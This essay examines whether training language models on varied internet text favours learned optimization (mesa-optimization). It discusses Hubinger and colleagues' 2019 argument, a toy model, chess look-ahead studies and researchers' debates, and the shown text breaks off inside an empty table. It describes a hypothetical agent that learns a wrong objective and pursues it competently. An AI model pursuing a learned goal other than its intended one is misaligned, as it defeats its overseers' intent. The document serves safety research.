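# Does the variety of internet text push language models toward learned optimization?

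## What is learned optimization, and how are language models trained?

Learned optimization, also called mesa-optimization, occurs when training produces a machine-learning model that itself searches among options as it runs and selects by some internal criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the word "mesa-optimization" from the Greek for "below", as a counterpart to "meta", because the model's search sits one level below the search that produced the model. The paper also argues that sufficiently varied training tasks favour models of this kind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from enormously varied text, so the argument seems to apply to them. Whether it does depends on what counts as optimization and on how these models learn.

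### Optimizers and heuristics

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that improve the network's score on examples. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates whether increasing or decreasing each weight would improve the score.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches possible weights for those that improve a score. Gradient descent is the base optimizer, and that score is the base objective. A trained network that also fits the definition is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its internal search is its mesa-objective.

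Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal process, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a lay introduction to the subject, gives the example of a network that labels photographs as dogs or cats by processing the features of each image, without weighing up ways of finding the answer.

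Such a network relies on heuristics, which here means narrow learned rules that give good answers on a limited class of inputs without comparing alternatives. In tic-tac-toe, a handful of rules (complete a line if you can, block your opponent's line if you must, and so on) covers every position. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a base optimizer therefore does not need to produce a mesa-optimizer for the game.

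Chess has far too many positions for such a list, and looking ahead improves play. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 2.7 billion weights on chess and other board games written out as text. They tested it with and without Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, the network scored about 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulated continuations per move and 3209 with 2,000. The 286-point gap between the lowest and highest ratings means that the stronger version should take roughly 84% of the points in games between the two. The ratings with search are rough, since the scale comes from fast games and the versions that search are too slow to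 play at that speed.

Although search improves chess play, a network that plays well does not necessarily search. Without a tree search, the network trained by Schultz and colleagues still reached a rating of 2923, which is very strong. This is partly because they took their training targets from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that does search, so training stored the results of Stockfish's searches in the weights. The distinction between playing with and without search is also less sharp than it looks, because even without a tree search, their network writes out a value for each of several legal moves before choosing one.

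The difference matters for safety because a model that optimizes may pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might have learned to seek red things instead, and in a maze with blue doors it would then navigate competently to the wrong object.

### Three senses of the term

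Writers use "learned optimization" for at least three different things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

In its strictest sense, learned optimization means search within a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, each forward pass produces the probabilities for the next piece of text. To search this way, the network has to compare options and choose among them in its internal activity, without writing out any intermediate steps.

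The best-known evidence comes from chess again. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the engine Leela Chess Zero with its tree search switched off, so the network had to pick a move from a single board in 15 layers of computation. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, reasoning that simple heuristics would probably fail on them. A small auxiliary model used the network's internal activity to identify the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy.

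Jenner and colleagues also intervened on the network to test whether it uses this information, since the information could be present without being used. They replaced the activity at the square where the later move would land with activity from a slightly altered board. In the tenth layer, this cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding two squares where they expected large effects anyway, the most sensitive other square gave an average drop of only 0.55. They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

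Looking ahead along one good line of moves doesn't require comparing several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the same network considers more than one sequence of moves and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks varies a lot from position to position. The nearest equivalent in a language model is latent planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes that word to appear and also shapes the words leading to it. Latent planning can also occur without comparing alternatives.

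Other authors use "learned optimization" to mean in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task from examples or instructions in the prompt while its weights stay the same. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to continue synthetic number sequences. They concluded that the networks had learned to fit a simple predictive model to each new sequence as it arrived, by something close to gradient descent. They call this a mesa-optimizer and cite the 2019 paper for the word. The process runs inside the forward pass, but it optimizes how well a prediction rule fits the data in the prompt. It doesn't choose among plans or actions, so it is much less concerning than the agent hunting for red objects.

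The third use is for search carried out in written reasoning, the intermediate text (often called a chain of thought) that a model produces and then reads before it gives a final answer. In this text, the model can propose a solution, find a mistake, go back and try something else. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, call this in-context search and note that it is prominent in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

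Wolf and colleagues' analysis shows why finding the earliest wrong step in a failed attempt can help a model so much. If each step of a solution is correct with a probability of at most *p*, a solution of *n* steps succeeds with a probability of at most *p* to the power *n*. With 90% per step and 50 steps, that is about half a percent, and starting over doesn't improve the odds. A model that finds the earliest wrong step can also rule out every continuation of it. Under their assumptions, the number of attempts needed then grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, while with independent attempts it grows exponentially. The advantage disappears if the model notices only late mistakes.

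Schultz and colleagues deliberately built a version of this by training their chess network to write out a search tree as text. Their Monte Carlo tree search falls outside all three senses because a separate hand-written program ran it.

Each finding in the following sections concerns search inside one forward pass, learning from the prompt, or search in written reasoning. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a model that backtracks in its written reasoning may not backtrack within a single forward pass.

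### Does an optimizer have to be a separate part?

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that implements an optimization process, not a component inside the network. They add that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an online essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, predicts that networks will have "a messy stack of heuristics" mixed with search-like abilities. It compares current networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. She has no time to calculate, so she relies on habits shaped by years of calculation. Her move approximates the result of a search, although she doesn't perform one.

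The main reason given is that compressed rules of thumb would usually make better use of a network's space than search would. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only so many steps in a row and cannot reuse the same component, so each repetition of a search step would need its own copy in a later layer. One commenter on the essay objected that the copies might be worth the space if they served many tasks, and that a network might well learn the textbook algorithm on problems small enough for its number of layers. This objection is especially relevant to language models, because varied training might favour a search routine that is useful across many kinds of text.

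The chess network Leela Chess Zero combines look-ahead with heuristics. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out which move the network would have chosen at each of its layers. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer already had the winning move but the final output was a different one. The signs of look-ahead were all still present, but the late layers favoured safe play, and most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from that preference, it played the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. Look-ahead and heuristics can therefore exist in the same network and favour different moves, so finding one of them does not show which decides the output. For language models, too, it is probably better to ask how much they optimize, and on which inputs, than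 whether they are optimizers.

### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks of stacked layers in which each position can draw on information from the positions before it. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. The model uses the same number of layers whether the next token is easy or hard to predict, so it can extend its chain of computation only by producing more tokens and reading them back.

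The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, consists of next-token prediction: the base optimizer adjusts the weights so that the model assigns high probability to each token of a recorded text, given the text before it. For a text of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the base objective is to make this loss small:

Loss = − [ log p(*x*₁) + log p(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log p(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) ]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 2.30. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.1, the model's probability for the whole text, and −log 0.1 is again 2.30. Predicting well token by token therefore amounts to giving high probability to entire texts. The loss grows steeply as the probability of the actual token falls, so confident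 mistakes are expensive. (The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues used squared error on continuous values instead, one of several ways in which they differ from the training of a language model.)

In this stage, the model predicts each word from the recorded text before it, never from its own earlier output. This technique is called teacher forcing. If the model gives a low probability to the fourth word of a sentence, the loss goes up, but the input for predicting the fifth word still contains the true fourth word. The model therefore doesn't practice continuing from its own mistakes, and may not learn some skills as a result.

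*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a family of two language models. The company pretrained one on 32 trillion tokens and the other on 33 trillion, with an additional objective of predicting more than one token ahead. It then trained separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the single model had generated.

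Reinforcement learning changes the base objective to the average reward that the model's outputs receive. The model produces its own output, a scoring method assigns a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model is called a policy, which is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it outputs or does. No recorded text determines the next word, so if the model makes a mistake on line three of a proof, it has to continue from there.

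In agentic training, the model acts in an environment, which consists of rules, tools, states and a scoring method. One environment, such as a computer with a code repository, can hold many tasks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing. The model might take many steps, such as running a test, reading the error message and editing a file, before it receives any reward. This training is closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions change what it observes next and its score depends on the result.

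Hubinger and colleagues mostly had reinforcement learning in mind when they argued in 2019 that variety favours search. Pretraining data is more varied than any environment people have designed, but the model only predicts text that somebody else has already written, and it is always given the correct words. Does pretraining on web text still create the pressure towards search that they described?

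## Why would varied training favour a model that optimizes?

A machine-learning system needs a certain amount of selection to behave well, and that selection can happen during training or at run time. Training can produce weights that already encode what to do in each situation, or weights that compute what to do when a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues argue that computing it at run time works better as situations become more varied, because stored behaviour has to cover every situation the model might meet, while run-time computation can all go towards the current one.

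They illustrate this with evolution. Evolution fixes most of a plant's behaviour in advance, and since that behaviour has to suit a wide range of conditions, it stays simple. An animal with a nervous system can adjust its response to what it senses, even in a situation that none of its ancestors faced.

This reasoning doesn't depend on rewards. When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted this part of their paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, one reader pointed out that a model trained only to predict sufficiently varied data might also become a mesa-optimizer.

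### The 2019 model

Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits. One bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. They suppose that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the trained model itself. Their model has four quantities:

- *P* is the number of bits that the base optimizer supplies, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
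- *N* is the number of instances that make up the environment, each of which needs a completely distinct policy.
- *x* is the number of bits of optimization that the trained model applies to each instance at run time.
- *f*(*x*) is the number of training bits it takes to produce a model that can do this.

Whatever training has left after paying *f*(*x*) goes into tuning the model's stored responses. Because no two instances share a policy, this tuning has to be split *N* ways. Run-time optimization doesn't have to be split, since the model applies all of it to whichever instance it faces. The total for each instance is therefore:

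(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the *x* that maximizes this total, provided that *f*(*x*) does not exceed *P*. One more bit at run time adds a full bit to every instance, while one more bit of tuning adds only 1/*N* of a bit. An extra run-time bit therefore raises the total as long as it uses up fewer than *N* bits of training, which is easier to satisfy when *N* is larger.

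The paper gives no numbers, but made-up ones can illustrate the model. Let *P* be 10,000 and let *f*(*x*) be *x*², so that each run-time bit takes more training than the one before. The best *x* is then *N*/2, up to a maximum of 100, where the optimizer uses up all the training.

| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Run-time share | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
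| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 40% | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 50 |

With 10 instances, the model relies almost entirely on stored responses, but with 200, training works best when it only builds an optimizer.

The amount of training also matters. If *P* is 100,000 and there are still 200 instances, the best *x* remains 100, but tuning now contributes 450 bits to each instance and the run-time share drops from 100% to 18%. Variety therefore has to be large relative to the amount of training for the run-time share to be high, and language models get enormous amounts of both.

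If an optimizer needs only *x*² bits, a very small one needs almost none, which is probably unrealistic. Suppose instead that any optimizer needs 2,500 bits on top of the *x*². At 100 instances, the best optimizer then gives a total of (10,000 − 2,500 − 2,500)/100 + 50 = 100, the same as tuning alone. With fewer instances, tuning alone gives a higher total. Just above 100, the best *x* jumps from zero to about 50, so a gradual increase in variety could produce a sudden change in the kind of model that training favours.

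Hubinger and colleagues note in a footnote that *x* must have some maximum, because a trained model has only so much computing power. A network with a fixed number of layers has such a limit within each forward pass. If *x* cannot exceed 20 in the original example, the model reaches the limit at 40 instances. At 1,000 instances, tuning adds only 9.6 bits, for a total of 29.6, compared with 100 without the limit. Further variety makes the total fall towards 20, because the model cannot add more optimization to make up for the lost tuning. With the fixed cost of 2,500, the limit also raises the break-even point from 100 instances to 145.

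Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training many systems on restricted tasks, instead of one system on everything, might make mesa-optimizers less likely. But they call their equation a toy model, and several of its assumptions are open to doubt.

### Do varied tasks need separate policies?

The model divides tuning by *N* on the assumption that tuning for one instance doesn't help with any other. But real tasks overlap. If every bit of tuning helps with 50 instances instead of one, training on 10,000 instances favours learned optimization no more than training on 200 completely distinct ones would.

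*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) shows how much tasks can share. The researchers trained agents on one set of tasks and then on another in the same simulated world, varying the layout, the objects involved and the structure of the subtasks one at a time. As the first set became more varied, the agents carried more of what they had learned over to the second, and the remaining gap shrank towards zero.

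This is partly because an agent that has learned what order to complete its subtasks in can reuse that order when the layout or objects change. New layouts may therefore add very little to *N*, even though they look like variety. Only variety in the structure of the subtasks also helped agents do better on the first set after they had trained on the second.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that their definition of *N* is vague. It is unclear, for example, whether *N* is larger for an environment that always has the same broad features with random details, or for one with two very different categories of instance that are each fairly uniform. They suggest holding variety constant at every level except one and asking what happens as that one changes. This avoids the problem in a thought experiment but doesn't help anyone measure *N* in a real collection of text.

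### Does variety make an optimizer harder to build?

In the equation, variety changes the benefit of an optimizer but not what training needs to produce one. The paper's justification is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment. In the forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called this claim "blatantly false" unless "optimizer" refers only to idealized optimizers that start with no knowledge of their surroundings. Practical optimizers depend on knowledge of their domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop, but very hard in general.

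Hubinger replied that the cost doesn't have to be completely independent of *N*. He thought it was enough for environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need, and much less in how hard that optimization is to do. Shah said his intuition was strongly the opposite, and the discussion ended there.

The disagreement greatly affects the result. Suppose the amount of training the optimizer requires in the example grows in proportion to the number of instances, as *x*² × *N*/100. The best *x* is then 50 for any number of instances up to 400. Beyond that, there isn't enough training available to reach 50, so the best *x* falls, to 25 at 1,600 instances. Run-time optimization still provides a growing share of the total, since tuning is spread more thinly, but variety no longer produces a more powerful optimizer.

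A theorem in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives Shah's side some support. It compares a planner that learns how to search with fixed search procedures, which use the same settings for every task. If different groups of tasks call for incompatible ways of searching, a sufficiently flexible learned planner can beat every fixed procedure because it adapts its search to each group. A planner therefore has more to learn about searching when tasks are varied than when they are uniform. The theorem shows that such a planner is possible but doesn't quantify the extra training required, which might grow much more slowly than *N*.

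Shah pointed out in the same discussion that search generalizes well only if a system can tell accurately what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, is given the rules of the game. The best-known systems for the video games StarCraft and Dota relied on training for most of the optimization instead. A language model has to learn whatever it knows about consequences, and the more varied its tasks, the more it has to learn before search helps.

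### Can gradient descent find an optimizer?

The equation assumes that training divides its effort in the best possible way. Gradient descent doesn't look ahead to find that division, because nearly every step has to improve the score immediately. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm reachable if a path of roughly steady improvement leads to it. They suggest that optimizers might be hard to reach because a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps.

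In the example with the fixed overhead, with 150 instances, the best optimizer gives a total of 87.5 bits per instance, while tuning alone gives 66.7. But the first 2,500 bits allocated to the optimizer bring no benefit, so a process that follows immediate improvement would put them into tuning and never reach the higher total.

However, a search algorithm may be able to develop gradually. Comparing two candidate moves is already a little better than considering one, and a network could build on that. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, which was trained by gradient descent, so gradient descent can produce some form of look-ahead, at least in chess.

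*P* is best understood as a rough stand-in for the amount of training, because its unit of measurement is loosely defined. One reader of the forum post asked how many times gradient descent halves the space it searches. Another suggested working out what share of all possible weight settings would reach a loss at least as low. If that share is one in 1,024, training has supplied 10 bits. The second reader admitted that the share isn't strictly well defined, because weights vary continuously.

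### The argument from compression

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training may favour optimizers because it tends to favour simple models. Researchers may penalize complexity deliberately, and a network's size limits how much it can store. A procedure for finding answers can be far shorter than a list of the answers. For example, chess, Go and shogi have vast numbers of positions, but a single strategy, search guided by heuristics, does well in all three games. Hubinger and colleagues also briefly suggest that predicting people might require optimization, since people often optimize.

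This argument can work without any variety. In a single maze with 10,000 junctions, each with two exits, storing the route takes up to 10,000 bits, one for each turn. A program that solves mazes is the same length however big the maze is. If training on that one maze favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a model that can solve every maze. Variety in the details still strengthens the effect, provided that the instances share some structure the model can compress, which random labels do not.

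Short programs can be slow, however. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage learned optimization, since it favours heuristics that are worked out during training and stored in the model. They also offer a conjecture, which they label speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also predicts that memory makes optimizers more likely, because a model that can save intermediate results and return to them has much more time to complete a search. The paper's example is a recurrent network, which passes information from one time step to the next. A transformer can do something similar by writing out its reasoning, so the same pressures might favour heuristics within a single forward pass and search in the text.

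### Is search too expensive?

The compression argument gives much more weight to a program's length than to the computation needed to run it. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that for neural networks computation should get more weight than length. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Taken to an extreme, this preference would lead them to sort a list by shuffling it until it happened to be in order, which is very easy to describe but extremely slow.

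A network's number of steps, arithmetic per step and memory are fixed before training, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to get the best approximate answer within those limits. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better policy. Vendrov thinks gradient descent selects for short descriptions far too weakly, if at all, to offset this disadvantage.

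Shah raised a similar objection in a discussion with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then its success would depend mostly on the heuristics that generated those plans.

Vendrov allows for exceptions, such as randomized mazes. These have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so search is at little disadvantage and a preference for simplicity could favour it. He also thinks evolution is a misleading precedent, because it has to compress the design of a brain into a limited amount of DNA, while gradient descent sets every weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues note the same difference.

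Researchers disagree about how strongly gradient descent favours short descriptions. Vendrov thinks it favours small weights, which is a different kind of simplicity. Wentworth argues that a policy with a short description constrains fewer weights. The other weights can then vary without changing the behaviour, so more settings of the network produce that policy and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov objected that if this were true, we should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. As he understood the evidence in 2022, performance dropped dramatically beyond a factor of about two.

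Lucius Bushnaq replied that the freedom may be spread across combinations of weights, in which case nobody could simply delete the spare weights. He also had early mathematical results hinting that the two kinds of simplicity roughly coincide. Vendrov said this would be a crux for him if it held up.

Wentworth's main reply is that the critics have the wrong kind of search in mind. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) describes someone planning a trip to the grocery store. Her calendar is nearly full and there are plenty of stores, so she first finds a free slot and then picks a store close to wherever she will be. She then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, and moves the trip to the end of the day. She does almost all of her planning by ruling out large groups of plans at once, rather than by listing thousands of complete plans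 and scoring each one.

She has also come up with her own heuristic. Wentworth calls the technique problem relaxation. It involves ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the answer as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest route a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful hint about which way to explore. The hint works for many starting points and exits in the same maze. In general, Wentworth expects heuristics to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so a model could learn them once and use them for many goals.

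A search routine of this kind can also call itself. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. One compact routine that accepts any goal could therefore replace many specialized ones, so Wentworth expects training on varied problems to favour it.

In response, Vendrov conceded that general methods for generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses distance estimates to decide where to look next. He still rejected the compression argument, and he pointed out that recursive search suits recurrent networks better than transformers, which cannot run the same layer again within a forward pass. Shah also said that he had overlooked the recursive part, but he still expected systems that are heavily tuned to their training domains,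 with search in a minor role.

Wentworth's case looks stronger for a language model's written reasoning than for a single forward pass. The model runs the same weights for every token it writes, so those weights need only one copy of a routine for breaking a problem into smaller ones. Within a forward pass, Vendrov's point about the fixed budget still applies.

### Does a general solution have to be a search?

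Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates multiple candidates and then returns the best one. Wentworth uses it for any process that takes in a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. One reader objected that this definition would cover practically every way of solving a problem, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems.

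Some general methods never compare candidate solutions. Vendrov's example is Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations by a fixed sequence of steps. Varied training might favour a general method like this, and the resulting model would not be an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it.

Small transformers have done much the same in experiments. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained them on sequences of balls drawn from urns, each with its own mixture of colours. A model can memorize the training urns, judge which of them the draws probably came from and predict accordingly. It can also ignore the training urns and predict from the colours drawn so far, adding one to each colour's count to allow for chance. With eight colours and 4 reds in 12 draws, this rule gives the next ball a (4 + 1)/(12 +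 8) = 25% chance of being red.

As the number of training urns increased, the models switched from memorizing to using the general rule. For intermediate numbers of urns, longer training switched them back to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression and classification. Both shifts are in the direction the 2019 equation suggests, since more instances favour the general rule and more training favours memorizing. But the general rule here is counting and dividing, which adapts to a new urn without searching through options.

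The urn experiments also provide evidence for the disputed claim that gradient descent favours simpler strategies, at least in small networks trained on artificial data. The models sometimes learned the general rule even though memorizing would have predicted their training data better. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. With that assumption, they could predict the models' outputs almost perfectly without looking at the weights. These results don't show that the simpler strategy will be a search.

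At the other extreme, some tasks seem to require search. A commenter on the forum post by Hubinger and colleagues proposed a game that starts with a random string of text. In each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B, and a function called SHA-256 then scrambles the result into a new string. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. About half of the 1,024 possible sequences of choices win, so a player who can calculate the results needs to try only a few. No simple rule of thumb is likely to do better than a coin toss.

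The reader was answering Shah's claim that heuristics alone can reach any level of performance. Shah replied that he had meant realistic tasks, which he didn't yet know how to define. He also suspected that a chess network that performs something like a tree search might stop if it were larger, because it could store more heuristics. Schultz and colleagues' chess network plays strongly without a tree search, which fits Shah's view that stored knowledge can achieve a lot, although the network may do some searching internally.

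The need for search seems to depend more on how much regularity the tasks have than on how many tasks there are. A model can handle an endless supply of new urns just by counting, but it has to try things out in even a single scrambling game if the game has no pattern to exploit.

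## In what sense does internet text contain many tasks?

Many web pages show a person doing a task, though they are rarely labelled as tasks. For example, a news article may quote a politician's remark in French and then translate it, or a long forum post may end with a one-line summary. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, that a language model could learn to translate, summarize and answer questions just by learning to predict pages like these.

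### Tasks in ordinary text

Radford and colleagues wanted more training tasks than anyone could build by hand. The two most ambitious attempts to train one language system on several tasks had used 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and an objective. For a system meant to learn how to handle tasks in general, each pair is only one training example, and machine-learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands.

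Text can supply many tasks because one string can hold the instruction, the input and the answer. A system that handles many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), since the right response to an English paragraph might be a French translation or a summary. If a page contains an English sentence, the words "in French" and then the French version, the model receives the input and the task before it predicts the output. Conventional training on translation would score only the French words, while next-token prediction scores every word, so a model that predicted the whole string as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. In preliminary experiments with neatly formatted strings, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with conventional training.

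Radford and colleagues speculated that this would also work with untidy web text. To find out, they trained GPT-2 on about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then gave it standard language tests without further training. When they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") to the end of a news article, GPT-2 produced something like a summary. Its output scored 21.4 with this hint and 15.0 without it, but three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

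GPT-2's ability to translate from French surprised OpenAI's researchers more, because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it credited the diversity of the dataset, which it said made the simple goal of predicting the next word include demonstrations of many tasks.

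The next version, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and did much better on these tests. On a set of questions about short documents, GPT-2 had scored 55 and GPT-3 scored 81.5, both without examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe GPT-3's learning as two loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent adjusts the weights over many documents, which gives the model a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, the model uses those skills to adapt to the task in the text in front of it. For example, if a page lists misspelled words with their corrections, the first few pairs make the later ones easier to predict, so training favors a model that picks up the pattern. Brown and colleagues illustrate the inner loop with sequences of repeated small tasks but warn that these are not typical of the training data.

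"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also leaves open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or recognizes tasks it learned in training. It suggests that the answer varies by task, since translation must come from training, while unscrambling words may be learned on the spot. This matters for the 2019 argument because a model that recognizes a familiar task relies on what training stored in its weights. Only a model that works out how to do a new task moves work from training to run time, and even that may not involve search.

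The multi-task view has since become common. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, calls next-word prediction on large datasets "massively multi-task learning". In one of his examples, the model has to predict the last word of a sentence about what Dartmouth students like to do on weekends. "Drink" and "study" both fit the grammar, so choosing between them takes some knowledge of students.

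### Does language modelling meet the conditions for mesa-optimization?

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asked why people saw signs of mesa-optimization in reinforcement-learning agents that kept improving after their weights were frozen, but not in GPT-3, which did the same. Evan Hubinger, who was first author on the 2019 paper, replied that he had long thought language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers".

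Hubinger didn't list the boxes. Memory looks like a doubtful one. According to the 2019 paper, it should make optimizers more likely, but GPT-3 carries no separate memory from one token to the next. Demski answered that GPT-3 can reconstruct whatever it needs from the text so far, and Hubinger accepted this.

Later in the discussion, another participant asked for a task that requires learning within a single step. Hubinger suggested language modelling, because predicting what a person will write next means learning from the prompt what that person is trying to do. The other participant agreed that this is learning in the everyday sense, but didn't think it necessarily requires an internal reinforcement-learning algorithm. Hubinger's example mainly supports learned optimization in the sense of in-context learning, and gives much less reason to expect a model that compares plans.

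### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. He concluded that a model trained to imitate human text can become more capable than the humans who wrote it, contrary to a common assumption.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to pick two primes, say 89 and 97, and multiply them to get 8,633. The model is given 8,633 first and has to find 89, after which it can get 97 by division. With large enough primes, no known method could find the factors in a reasonable time, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it.

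Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper records outcomes that the scientists themselves may not have been able to predict. An author may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token. Even a person's mistakes are harder to predict than to make. He concludes that the task these models train on is harder than being a human.

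The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied that this comparison proves less than Yudkowsky claims, because human brains also work partly by minimizing their errors in predicting sensory input. That task has no upper limit on its difficulty either. For example, a physicist who analyses particle collisions is using a brain to predict the readings of an extremely complicated detector. If unlimited difficulty implied unlimited ability, people would have unlimited ability too.

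Kulveit thinks the predictor's limits matter much more. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, and a perfect predictor would succeed, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what people can do. A model with limited capacity would similarly waste it by trying to work out exactly which nonsense word someone is about to invent. It would do better to use that capacity on patterns that are easier to learn.

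Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitation stops at the human level. Kulveit agreed that the claim is false but rejected Yudkowsky's reasoning. Yudkowsky seems right that imitation need not stop there, because the loss keeps falling as predictions improve, whether or not any human could make them. Kulveit's objection matters more for learned optimization, because the data can contain a task that isn't worth the capacity needed to learn it.

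### Does predicting planners take planning?

Text might also favour optimizers because people wrote it, and people often optimize. Hubinger and colleagues think a system that reasons about people will probably need machinery for reasoning about optimization, which it could then use to optimize. They suggest that predicting someone's behaviour could require running a process similar to human judgement, including motives for preferring one decision to another. Modelling people could help even with text that isn't about them, because a model of the writer is a good starting point for predicting whatever they write.

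Suppose a web page contains emails negotiating the price of a used car. The buyer has offered $4,000 and the seller wants $5,000. To predict the buyer's next reply, a model could represent what the buyer wants, consider several possible offers and pick the one that seems best for the buyer. This would be a small search, with the buyer's goal as the criterion.

But the model could also have learned that people in this position tend to split the difference. Such habits probably predict most human behaviour well, partly because people rely on habits themselves. Even when the person did search, the model may be able to store typical results, as Schultz and colleagues' chess network did with moves that Stockfish had evaluated.

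A model that simulates someone's planning won't necessarily adopt that person's goal. A physics simulation can calculate the motion of a guided missile without trying to hit anything. Similarly, a language model might represent the buyer's goal in one document and the seller's in the next, and use each only to predict words. This could still count as search within a forward pass, but it is very different from the agent that seeks red objects in every maze. Hubinger and colleagues worry that mechanisms developed for prediction could be reused to choose the model's own outputs. The presence of planners in the data doesn't show how likely that is.

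### What does it take to predict different documents?

Some made-up examples show how much documents differ in what they require:

| Document | What helps to predict it | Does comparing options help? |
|---|---|---|
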